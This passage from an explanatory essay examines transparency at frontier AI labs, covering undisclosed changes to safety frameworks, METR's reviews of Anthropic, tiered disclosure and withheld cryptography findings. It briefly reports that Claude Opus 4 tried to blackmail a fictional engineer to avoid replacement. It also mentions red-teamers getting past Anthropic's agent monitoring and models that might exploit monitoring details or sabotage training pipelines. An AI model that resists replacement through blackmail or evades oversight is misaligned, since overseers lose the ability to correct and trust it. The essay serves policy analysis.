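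The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as unidentified, while the lenient version counts only changes that the account omits entirely. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical lab, makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog describes four properly, mentions the subject of another three without saying what changed, and omits the last three. Halden's strict rate is 60% (6 out of 10), and its lenient rate is 30% (3 out of 10).

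The real figures were close to these. Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts left 64% of these changes unidentified on the strict standard and 30% on the lenient one. Both percentages exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, which published no account of them.

Across all 12 revisions, the companies made just over 300 changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions count as changes, the share that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to slightly under half.

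Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, they did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to make clear that they had weakened it. Zhu doesn't claim that they meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new policies they worked on.

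The exact numbers warrant caution. Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. The lenient rate was 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. On a sample of 50 items, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's final codes. The finding that accounts leave out roughly half or more of the changes therefore looks fairly safe, but the lenient figure depends heavily on how the coder separates silent changes from partially announced ones.

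The new laws don't solve this problem. SB 53 requires a lab to justify a revised framework, and the EU Code calls for an explanation of how and why it changed, but a company can satisfy either with a few general sentences. Zhu proposes requiring labs to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would provide most of this information with almost no effort. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the markings showed all five material changes, but the company's written summaries didn't identify two of them.

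### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's most famous promise has undergone both kinds of revision. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause training, delay releases or both whenever its models became too capable for its existing safety measures. A year later it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's changelog. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to stop training a model that turned out to need stronger security than the company had, until it had put that security in place.

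Anthropic removed this commitment openly on February 24, 2026. It now promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only while it believes its lead is significant. The promise therefore doesn't apply when a competitor is close behind. The company explained at length that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that the industry would have to deal with the remaining risks together.

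Even this account of more than 14,000 words was incomplete. The revision made 86 material changes, of which Zhu counted 58 as unidentified on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic had published a redline with its previous revision but not with this one. Readers of its explanation would not have learned, for example, that it had stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

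Anthropic seems to have faced very few consequences for dropping its promise. SB 53 required it to publish the new policy and a justification, and it did. No regulator, investor or large customer is known to have penalized it. Four days after the change, Claude was gaining customers from the boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. These customers were rewarding Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands, and many had probably never heard of the dropped promise.

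Anthropic published a redline with each of its next four revisions. Critics may have prompted this, or the company may have returned to its earlier practice of using redlines. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the old commitment would have stopped any training in 2026. The announced change gave everyone a chance to object, which the earlier, unannounced change hardly did, but nobody with power over the company objected.

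### What outside evaluators can see and say

Third-party evaluators can examine unpublished material, but only what a lab lets them see. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026 it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it received an unredacted version and other confidential material (METR, 2026). It also used the public system card, other researchers' work and its own measurements of the model.

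Such access doesn't guarantee agreement. In February, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research to be very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this judgment, though METR did not claim that the risk was high. After both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so outside criticism probably improved what the public could read.

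METR has also studied how labs use AI internally, which the labs rarely describe in public. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know that someone outside the companies has seen it and judged whether it mattered to the conclusions.

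How much readers can rely on such statements depends partly on who pays the evaluator. METR has said that it is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The auditors that Illinois will require may be less independent, because the labs will probably hire them, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Unpaid evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, though a weaker one, because a lab that dislikes one review can refuse to cooperate with the next. No American law yet in force requires labs to give METR access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give evaluators more access, but these promises are voluntary, and labs have revised similar ones before.

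An evaluator also needs the right to publish what it finds. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report because the report contained sensitive information. A lab may reasonably check a report for secrets, but if it can also block the report for other reasons, readers can't know whether the evaluator left out worse findings. A contract could protect secrets without giving the lab a veto over the conclusions if it let the lab remove only specific kinds of information and let the evaluator say when a removal mattered.

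METR's review of October 20, 2026, shows why that second condition matters. It examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

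Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version of the report. These led METR to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding them, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But anyone who relied only on the published report would have overestimated the monitoring. They could correct that impression only because Anthropic had shown the examples to an outsider and METR was free to say that the examples had changed its view.

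## What is the case for demanding transparency?

Many people want disclosure to depend less on a lab's goodwill. They make four main arguments, which support telling different things to different people.

### Four arguments for disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, disagreed about SB 1047, but soon after its veto they set out what they agreed on in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The labs all say that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, but they do the most advanced research themselves and rarely publish it. Kokotajlo and Ball argue that voters and legislators who don't know what the labs are building may pass a harmful law or miss the need for a useful one. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without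 corporate transparency* makes a similar point about political leaders, who know very little about AI but hear new proposals for regulating it almost every day.

This argument assumes that outsiders should have a say in AI policy, that they need inside information to use it well, and that they would use the information if they had it. The last assumption is the weakest, since most voters will never read a system card. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote detailed bills from what was already public, so Kokotajlo and Ball go too far when they call deliberation without disclosure "simply impossible". Secrecy can even be a reason for stricter rules, because a legislator who doesn't know what a model can do may want it tested before release.

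Kokotajlo and Ball also argue that people have a democratic right to know which goals and principles companies train powerful AI systems to follow. This claim doesn't depend on anyone using the information, so evidence about the effects of disclosure can't refute it. But the claim applies much better to documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec than to technical test results.

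The people making these arguments would benefit from disclosure. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and could learn a lot from reports on unreleased models. Academics would get data for their research. Ball and Kokotajlo recommend transparency partly because they think it has fewer drawbacks than other regulation, which also makes it attractive to people who want to avoid stricter rules.

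A more practical argument is that outside experts find mistakes the labs have missed, and the evidence for it is better. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get around part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways past safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

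All these testers had access to systems or material that the public couldn't see. Their successes are a good reason to give experts access, but a weaker reason to publish more. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The article suggests that outside experts might have caught it, and they might have, but publishing the results of those tests wouldn't have helped them much. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which also works on AI safety, and that the article's author has a partner at Google DeepMind.

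Disclosure can also give people time to prepare. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, biosecurity officials need to know before anyone can buy access to it. Kokotajlo and Ball propose that a lab tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The lab would disclose that the capability exists but not how the lab achieved it, and a government institute could relay the disclosure without naming the company. Anthropic showed that early warning is possible when it reported a large jump in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model.

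A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it in time. Attackers and rival labs would hear a public announcement too, so the argument is strongest for telling governments and threatened industries first. It also depends on labs defining dangerous capabilities clearly, which few do.

The fourth argument, about promises, comes from Anthropic. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers be required to publish a safety framework and system cards, and that lying about compliance with the framework be illegal. Labs already published such documents voluntarily, but Anthropic argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing the documents as models became more powerful. A ban on lying would also let existing whistleblower laws protect employees who exposed lies.

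The proposal suited Anthropic, which already did most of what the law would require, so the main burden would have fallen on competitors that disclosed less. Anthropic also warned against rigid government standards, which could have burdened it much more. Its example thresholds, around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, would have exempted small companies.

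Anthropic's conduct is the best reason to doubt the argument. Less than eight months later, it dropped its commitment to pause training, even though California's disclosure law was already in force. Such a law can keep a document public, but it doesn't make the lab honor the promises in it unless someone penalizes the lab for breaking them.

### Who has to respond

All these arguments, except the claim about rights, need someone to respond to the information. Researchers have been able to study when people respond, because governments have required companies to disclose calories, car safety ratings and many other things. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" in which people must notice the information, understand it and change what they do. The company must then notice their response and improve in the way the policy intended.

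Restaurant hygiene grades show how this can work or fail. A diner sees a C in the window and eats elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost sales and cleans the kitchen. But the kitchen stays dirty if diners don't understand the grade, or if the owner blames the lost sales on bad weather. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, an earlier comparison of eight US disclosure systems, found that they worked only when both the people using the information and the companies disclosing it made it part of their everyday decisions.

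Weil and colleagues advise against relying on disclosure when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when the risk is hard to explain, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They also think a ban may be better when people would respond to disclosure so differently that an unacceptable hazard would remain, as with mercury in food. Frontier AI has at least the first two problems. There is no agreed score for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and a customer who wants help with an essay has little reason to look for one.

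The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more sceptical still. According to Bubb's review of their book, they find that mandated disclosure has repeatedly failed because most people don't want to make so many careful decisions. This is a strong objection to expecting ordinary customers to compare system cards, but a much weaker one to giving information to regulators and evaluators, whose job is to read it. Weil and colleagues also stress that third parties can interpret complicated data for everyone else, although these groups may have agendas of their own.

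### The restaurants of Los Angeles

The best-known success for disclosure began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used records of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, tax data on the revenue of about 13,500 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped separate its effects from other trends.

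The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores hadn't affected restaurants' revenue before, but afterwards a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which was especially important because scores can also rise when inspectors become more lenient. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and the illness finding came up in most of the debates about grades that researchers have traced.

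That finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report. They found that contaminated eggs had been the main cause of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, one of the largest in the state's history. Illness was already falling across the region when the grades appeared. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

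Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its rules that year, but the analysis still showed about the same effect. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but conceded that the drop in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could explain some of the decline after the grades were introduced, but not the decline before. The 20% figure is therefore poor evidence for disclosure.

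Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. Customers and owners probably responded to the grades, but without the illness result it is harder to rule out that lenient inspectors raised the scores. The Transparency Policy Project reports evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspections in New York.

How customers receive the information also matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp to show hygiene scores on the review site, where people were already choosing restaurants. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

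Voluntary schemes leave more gaps. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their grades online, they posted them after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with poor results were generally less willing to post, but the best A-grade restaurants posted less often than weaker A-grade ones. Customers therefore couldn't assume that a missing grade was a bad one. Likewise, when a lab declines to publish a test result, outsiders can't assume the result was bad.

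### The Toxics Release Inventory

Pollution is a closer parallel to AI because both can harm people who buy nothing from the company. Since 1987, many US manufacturing plants have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, but the law that created it doesn't require them to pollute less.

Reported releases nevertheless fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). Most of the reduction came in the first five years, perhaps because companies made the cheapest changes first. Graham and Miller also point to other causes, including stricter air pollution controls after 1990 and changes in the price of recycling.

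Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare plants before and after disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) instead compared oil refineries in states and counties with different rules. The refineries had become much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the data came out. Bui corrected for every company's data coming out on the same day and found no significant effect for oil companies.

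Bui concluded that disclosure most probably worked by giving state and local governments information they could use to regulate. *Information Disclosure Policy*, a study of state programmes, is broadly consistent with this. States that simply passed on the data reduced the total weight of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks, which fell in states that processed the data.

Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts could come from plants that stopped reporting a chemical because they had fallen below the reporting threshold. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with government air monitoring and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the monitor readings.

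Companies sometimes responded before anyone could punish them. The Transparency Policy Project reports that some large firms cut their pollution drastically as soon as they had to disclose it. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that ranked local polluters and let visitors send a protest to a company's president. Graham and Miller recount that the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members almost immediately that they would have to cut releases further.

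Requiring a lab to write a safety framework could also do some good, even if few outsiders read it. In the 1990s, 14 states made plants review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* examined about 31,000 plants and found a measurable improvement at those subject to the rules. Safety frameworks are similar to these plans, but a lab has no measure of the risk from its models comparable to the weight of the chemicals a plant releases.

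This record supports disclosure to people who can act on the information, such as regulators, large customers and evaluators. The public still benefits from a version it can read, because journalists and campaigners can use it to press those people to act. Putting another long report on its website is much less likely to change what a lab does.

### What to ask about internal use

Outsiders know least about how labs use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, propose a detailed list of what labs should disclose about this use. The list covers models that do sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. It includes publicly available models, because a model that can alter its successor's training is a concern whether or not customers have access to it.

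| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how much computing power they use | Outsiders can see how quickly AI research is speeding up | Rivals may learn the lab's strategy and race to catch up |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people check | Outsiders can see where a mistake or sabotage might spread | The lab may reveal its working methods or attract criticism |
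| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors its models, and how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, could exploit the details |
| Governance | Who can use the models, what uses the lab forbids, and how it responds to incidents | Outsiders can see who controls powerful systems | Managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

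Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits with little downside: the worrying behaviours a lab watches for and how it plans to respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and what share of changes to the training pipeline (the software and data used to train its models) a human expert reviews. An error or sabotage in the pipeline could pass unnoticed into the next model.

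Suppose that in January, people and AI agents at Halden, the hypothetical lab, make 2,000 changes to the pipeline. Human experts review 1,800 of them (90%), leaving 200 unreviewed. By June, agents have raised the total to 20,000 changes, and experts review 6,000 (30%), leaving 14,000 unreviewed. Halden could truthfully say that its staff were reviewing more than three times as many changes as before. But a regulator who saw the percentages would know that human oversight was falling behind, and Halden could report them without revealing any code.

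The percentage also has weaknesses. Halden could push it back up by telling reviewers to approve changes after a glance, and an expert who reads every line would count the same as one who skims an AI's summary. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want to know how the lab reviews changes, and they suggest that a later version could include the number of defects reviewers found. A low percentage could damage the lab's reputation or show rivals how far it had automated its research, so they accept that the figure may be better suited to a confidential report.

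They recommend that a lab report at least every 90 days, and sooner if it significantly changes how it uses its models. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. A regular report would cover more than a system card, which comes out only when a lab releases a model and may omit work unrelated to that model.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think labs have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later hold the written record against them. That looks optimistic given the pollution data, because plants also filed written records and some of their figures didn't match the monitors. Evaluators would need access to a sample of the underlying logs to check whether Halden's reviewers had reviewed anything.

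### Risk reports or safety cases?

Someone still has to draw conclusions from the facts that labs disclose. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted labs to publish safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Under their proposal, the public and scientists could criticise a safety case, but no regulator would have to approve it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues for risk reports rather than safety cases in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. These reports would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions the lab can't answer, without having to conclude whether the risk is high or low. Redwood worries that researchers who have to write a safety case will start looking for reasons to believe a model is safe. The pressure would be worse because the company would probably go ahead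 even if the case were poor. Researchers writing a risk report can also play down danger, but they have to look for bad news.

One objection to risk reports is that they misplace the burden of proof. A lab that creates a danger should have to show that the danger is acceptably small. Evidence about new models is often sparse, and the lab controls most of it and can choose not to look for more. The public may conclude that the lab should proceed if it hears only that there is no compelling evidence of danger, and is more likely to ask for a pause if it hears that the lab can't show its model is safe.

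Redwood Research agrees that the burden belongs with the developer. But it expects that labs would respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones, and that pointing this out wouldn't be enough to stop them. It wants labs to say openly when they can no longer make a convincing case for safety. A lab could also include a safety case in its risk report, where outside reviewers could criticise it.

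Whether a safety case or a risk report is better depends on whether a regulator can refuse permission. If one can, a safety case requires the lab to persuade the regulator, and a bad one has consequences. No US regulator has that power over frontier models, so for now a risk report will probably tell outsiders more. The objection still has force, though, because METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report didn't oblige the company to stop anything. A regulator who required a convincing safety case could have refused permission because of the same criticism.

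Redwood Research wants outside reviewers with no financial ties to a lab to check the lab's risk report before publication. The lab would publish rules for what it may redact, and the reviewers would say whether it had followed them and whether it had removed important evidence of risk. Because this would be expensive, Redwood Research is open to not requiring the full process until AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast or could do some entry-level technical jobs. Labs have probably reached at least one of those points. Charnock and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Individual productivity isn't the same as the pace of research, but a gain that large leaves little reason to wait.

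## What is the case against demanding transparency?

Even supporters of disclosure accept that labs should withhold some information. Redwood Research would let a lab redact its most valuable trade secrets, and possibly very dangerous information, from a risk report. Opponents think disclosure has other drawbacks that redaction can't fix.

### Attackers and rivals

If a lab publishes a detailed account of how it monitors its models, attackers can learn what the monitoring misses. Rivals can learn from disclosures too, and in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why that might be dangerous. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the front, which makes it harder for the leader to pause. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a working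 system safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it would fall behind someone less careful. A small lead also makes it harder to adopt a safety measure that slows the system down. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's current policy fits this argument, since the company promises to delay development only when it is clearly ahead. But a close race doesn't rule out every pause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks.

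Bostrom's argument is also mainly about publishing code and scientific insights, which safety campaigners rarely ask frontier labs to do. He thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably good for present and future generations, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a developer's safety work and supervise its plans. He was less sure about openness on capabilities.

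Capabilities are still the difficult case. If Halden, the hypothetical lab, reported that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own research, voters would learn that AI research was speeding up, but rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish some facts after a short delay and give others only as relative figures. A relative figure would hide the size of Halden's computing budget but still reveal the shift towards research that would alarm a rival. For cases like this, Charnock and colleagues recommend a confidential report. Disclosure might also slow a race if each lab had overestimated the others, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

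### The withheld cryptography findings

A recent discovery makes the security objection more concrete. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They added that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

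The case for secrecy is especially strong when a lab finds a way to break encryption, because replacing encryption takes years and the lab can't take back a method once it has published it. American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

The labs don't keep all such research secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a post-quantum signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. So Anthropic published attacks that put nobody at risk and withheld those that might, roughly as security researchers normally do with software flaws.

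Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports this kind of caution. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes it from slowing down the research, which VandeHei reports the government had asked the labs to do. She argues that decades of open attack and review made modern cryptography strong, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and secrecy will give defenders time but not lasting protection.

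### The costs of telling only a few

The usual answer to the security objection is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary while regulators and trusted evaluators get the details. The labs handled the cryptography findings roughly this way, and the drawbacks appeared within days.

The government warned the public on December 2 without naming any affected algorithm, and the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards didn't name one in its short statement the next day. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access if they speak. Without official details, the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised everyone to assume that the two main types of web encryption were affected, and a programmer tried to work out the weak algorithm from the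 wording of official guidance. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that a common algorithm was "broken", while a former National Security Agency (NSA) official said people were reading too much into the warnings.

Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption in a hurry, which would cost more than a planned change and could take important systems offline. The government could perhaps have prevented some of the confusion by naming the algorithm and keeping the method secret, but that would also have told attackers where to look.

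The people who receive confidential information may also have their own interests. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody fixes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. No public evidence shows that it did, and outsiders cannot check.

Confidential disclosure can also give officials power that the public can't see. According to the legal journal Just Security, under a June 2026 executive order the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" through a testing process whose details are classified. The government then gets access to those models for 30 days. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime",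 though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is much more critical. The executive order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use. The administration finished writing its rules for frontier models in August and didn't release them. The think tank, which often opposes the president, warns that under secret rules he could block one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. That abuse is hypothetical, but secret rules would make a real one hard to detect. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, followed up on October 13 with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in which he wrote that the framework was still unpublished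 and that it was unclear which models it covered or who had access to it.

These are good reasons to hold the recipients to account, but not to withhold information from them. The government could publish its rules and the number of models it has held back without revealing how it tests models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to make the executive branch disclose any restrictions it places on a model, and to let courts review those restrictions.

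Labs could also report to more than one body. Redwood Research suggests letting several outside groups with different views read a mostly unredacted risk report. A group might have to prove that it can keep secrets, and its members might have to agree not to take money from any AI company for five years. If one group missed a problem or played it down, another might catch it. But each additional group could also leak what it reads. Redwood Research also concedes that a lab's staff may share less with each other if an outsider working among them could report what they say.

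### The penalty for candour

A lab that tests thoroughly for problems and publishes them can seem more dangerous than one that does little testing. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it. Headlines around the world focused on Claude, although Anthropic had designed the test and chosen to publish the result. A month later, the company published similar tests in which competitors' models also resorted to blackmail.

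Governments can penalize a lab for disclosing risks much more heavily than newspapers can. In April 2026, Anthropic warned the public about its Mythos model's hacking abilities before releasing it, and by June, Mythos was one of the two models under export controls. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over its Pentagon contract, so the warning may not have been the main reason for the controls. But another lab could easily conclude that frank warnings lead to government restrictions.

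There is no clear public evidence that any lab has published less for this reason. Anthropic, which has probably had the most bad publicity from its own tests, later published its 186-page risk report in August, which included embarrassing admissions. Companies' average transparency score fell in 2025, but they had other reasons to say less, such as stronger competition.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a lab that suppressed a result would be unlikely to explain why, and a lab that never ran the test would have nothing to suppress. Redwood Research thinks more transparency could lead companies to avoid tests that might reveal problems. Charnock and colleagues accept that even confidential reports carry some risk for a lab, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. They argue that finding problems early is still in the lab's interest, because an undetected problem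 can become a serious incident. That may be less true for a manager who has to meet a release date than for the company as a whole.

The best reply is to require the same disclosures from every lab, so that publishing bad news no longer makes one company stand out. California's law partly does this, but it lets labs choose their own tests. Suppose Halden tests its model on 2,000 difficult scenarios and catches it deceiving users in 60 of them, or 3%. A competitor tries 100 easy scenarios and finds no deception. Both comply with the law, but Halden gets the bad headlines. If an outside evaluator then ran Halden's 2,000 scenarios on the competitor's model and found 140 cases of deception, or 7%, readers would see that Halden's model deceived users less often.

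A uniform duty therefore needs to require every lab to undergo some tests, preferably run by an outsider. A regulator could also reward early reports. American aviation authorities, for example, waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots promptly report. A similar rule for labs would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a company could excuse almost anything by reporting it.

### Looking safe and being safe

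Public pressure can affect what a lab shows people more than what it does. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors changes to AI companies' policies, warns that campaigners can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better. He criticises a campaign that opposed labs' safety policies as inadequate and ran advertisements quoting lab leaders who had admitted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought those leaders might learn to keep quiet, and that labs might stop publishing policies that were useful but incomplete.

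He contrasts this with Mercy for Animals, an animal welfare group that publicly praised the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise about how its suppliers would treat chickens. The group probably still objected to much of what happened on the suppliers' farms. By praising Popeyes, it showed other chains that they would get credit for moving ahead of their competitors.

Two commenters disagreed with Johnston. One argued that the public should know what lab leaders believe, and would reasonably ask why they were building something they thought so dangerous. The other thought the leaders would almost certainly not go quiet, because they would lose control of the debate. So far, events have supported the second commenter. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both warned publicly about AI's dangers in 2026, long after critics began quoting such warnings against them. But speaking about danger can make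 a company look responsible, so this doesn't answer Johnston's main point.

His point applies to disclosure because outsiders can reward only what they can see. If journalists and investors compare labs by the quality of their safety documents, a lab can improve its standing by hiring better writers. Campaigners can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the results of outside tests or a record of whether the lab delayed a release after its model failed one.

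Critics can also condemn what a company discloses while praising it for disclosing it. When the share of changes to Halden's training pipeline that its experts reviewed fell from 90% to 30%, a campaign could have condemned the fall and still praised the company for reporting it. Some reporters would leave out the praise, but Halden's managers would at least hear that critics would have treated the company worse for hiding the figure.

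### Seeing without understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more basic objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). In Zhu's summary, they argued that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. They also pointed out that information does little for people who have no power to act on it, and that a company can hide important information by publishing a lot of unimportant material.

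If a lab published all the numbers that make up an AI model, readers still wouldn't know how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation. The lab's own researchers don't fully know either. Publishing the numbers would be the most complete disclosure possible, but also one of the most dangerous, because anyone could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Written policies have a similar problem, though they should be easier to understand. A redline shows every edit to a safety framework, but not which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment. An explanation without the original text isn't enough either. Zhu found that Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document whose wording closely follows California's law, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions. Readers therefore can't check the list against the earlier text.

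The answer is to let someone ask the lab questions. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions when METR reviewed its pilot sabotage report. In Bovens's definition, the right to ask questions is part of what separates accountability from publication. Most people will never question a lab themselves, but they can read the conclusions of someone who has. Nobody can yet measure some of the most important properties of a model, so an evaluator won't always have an answer. It is then most useful for the evaluator to publish that neither it nor the lab knows.

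### Disclosure in place of stronger rules

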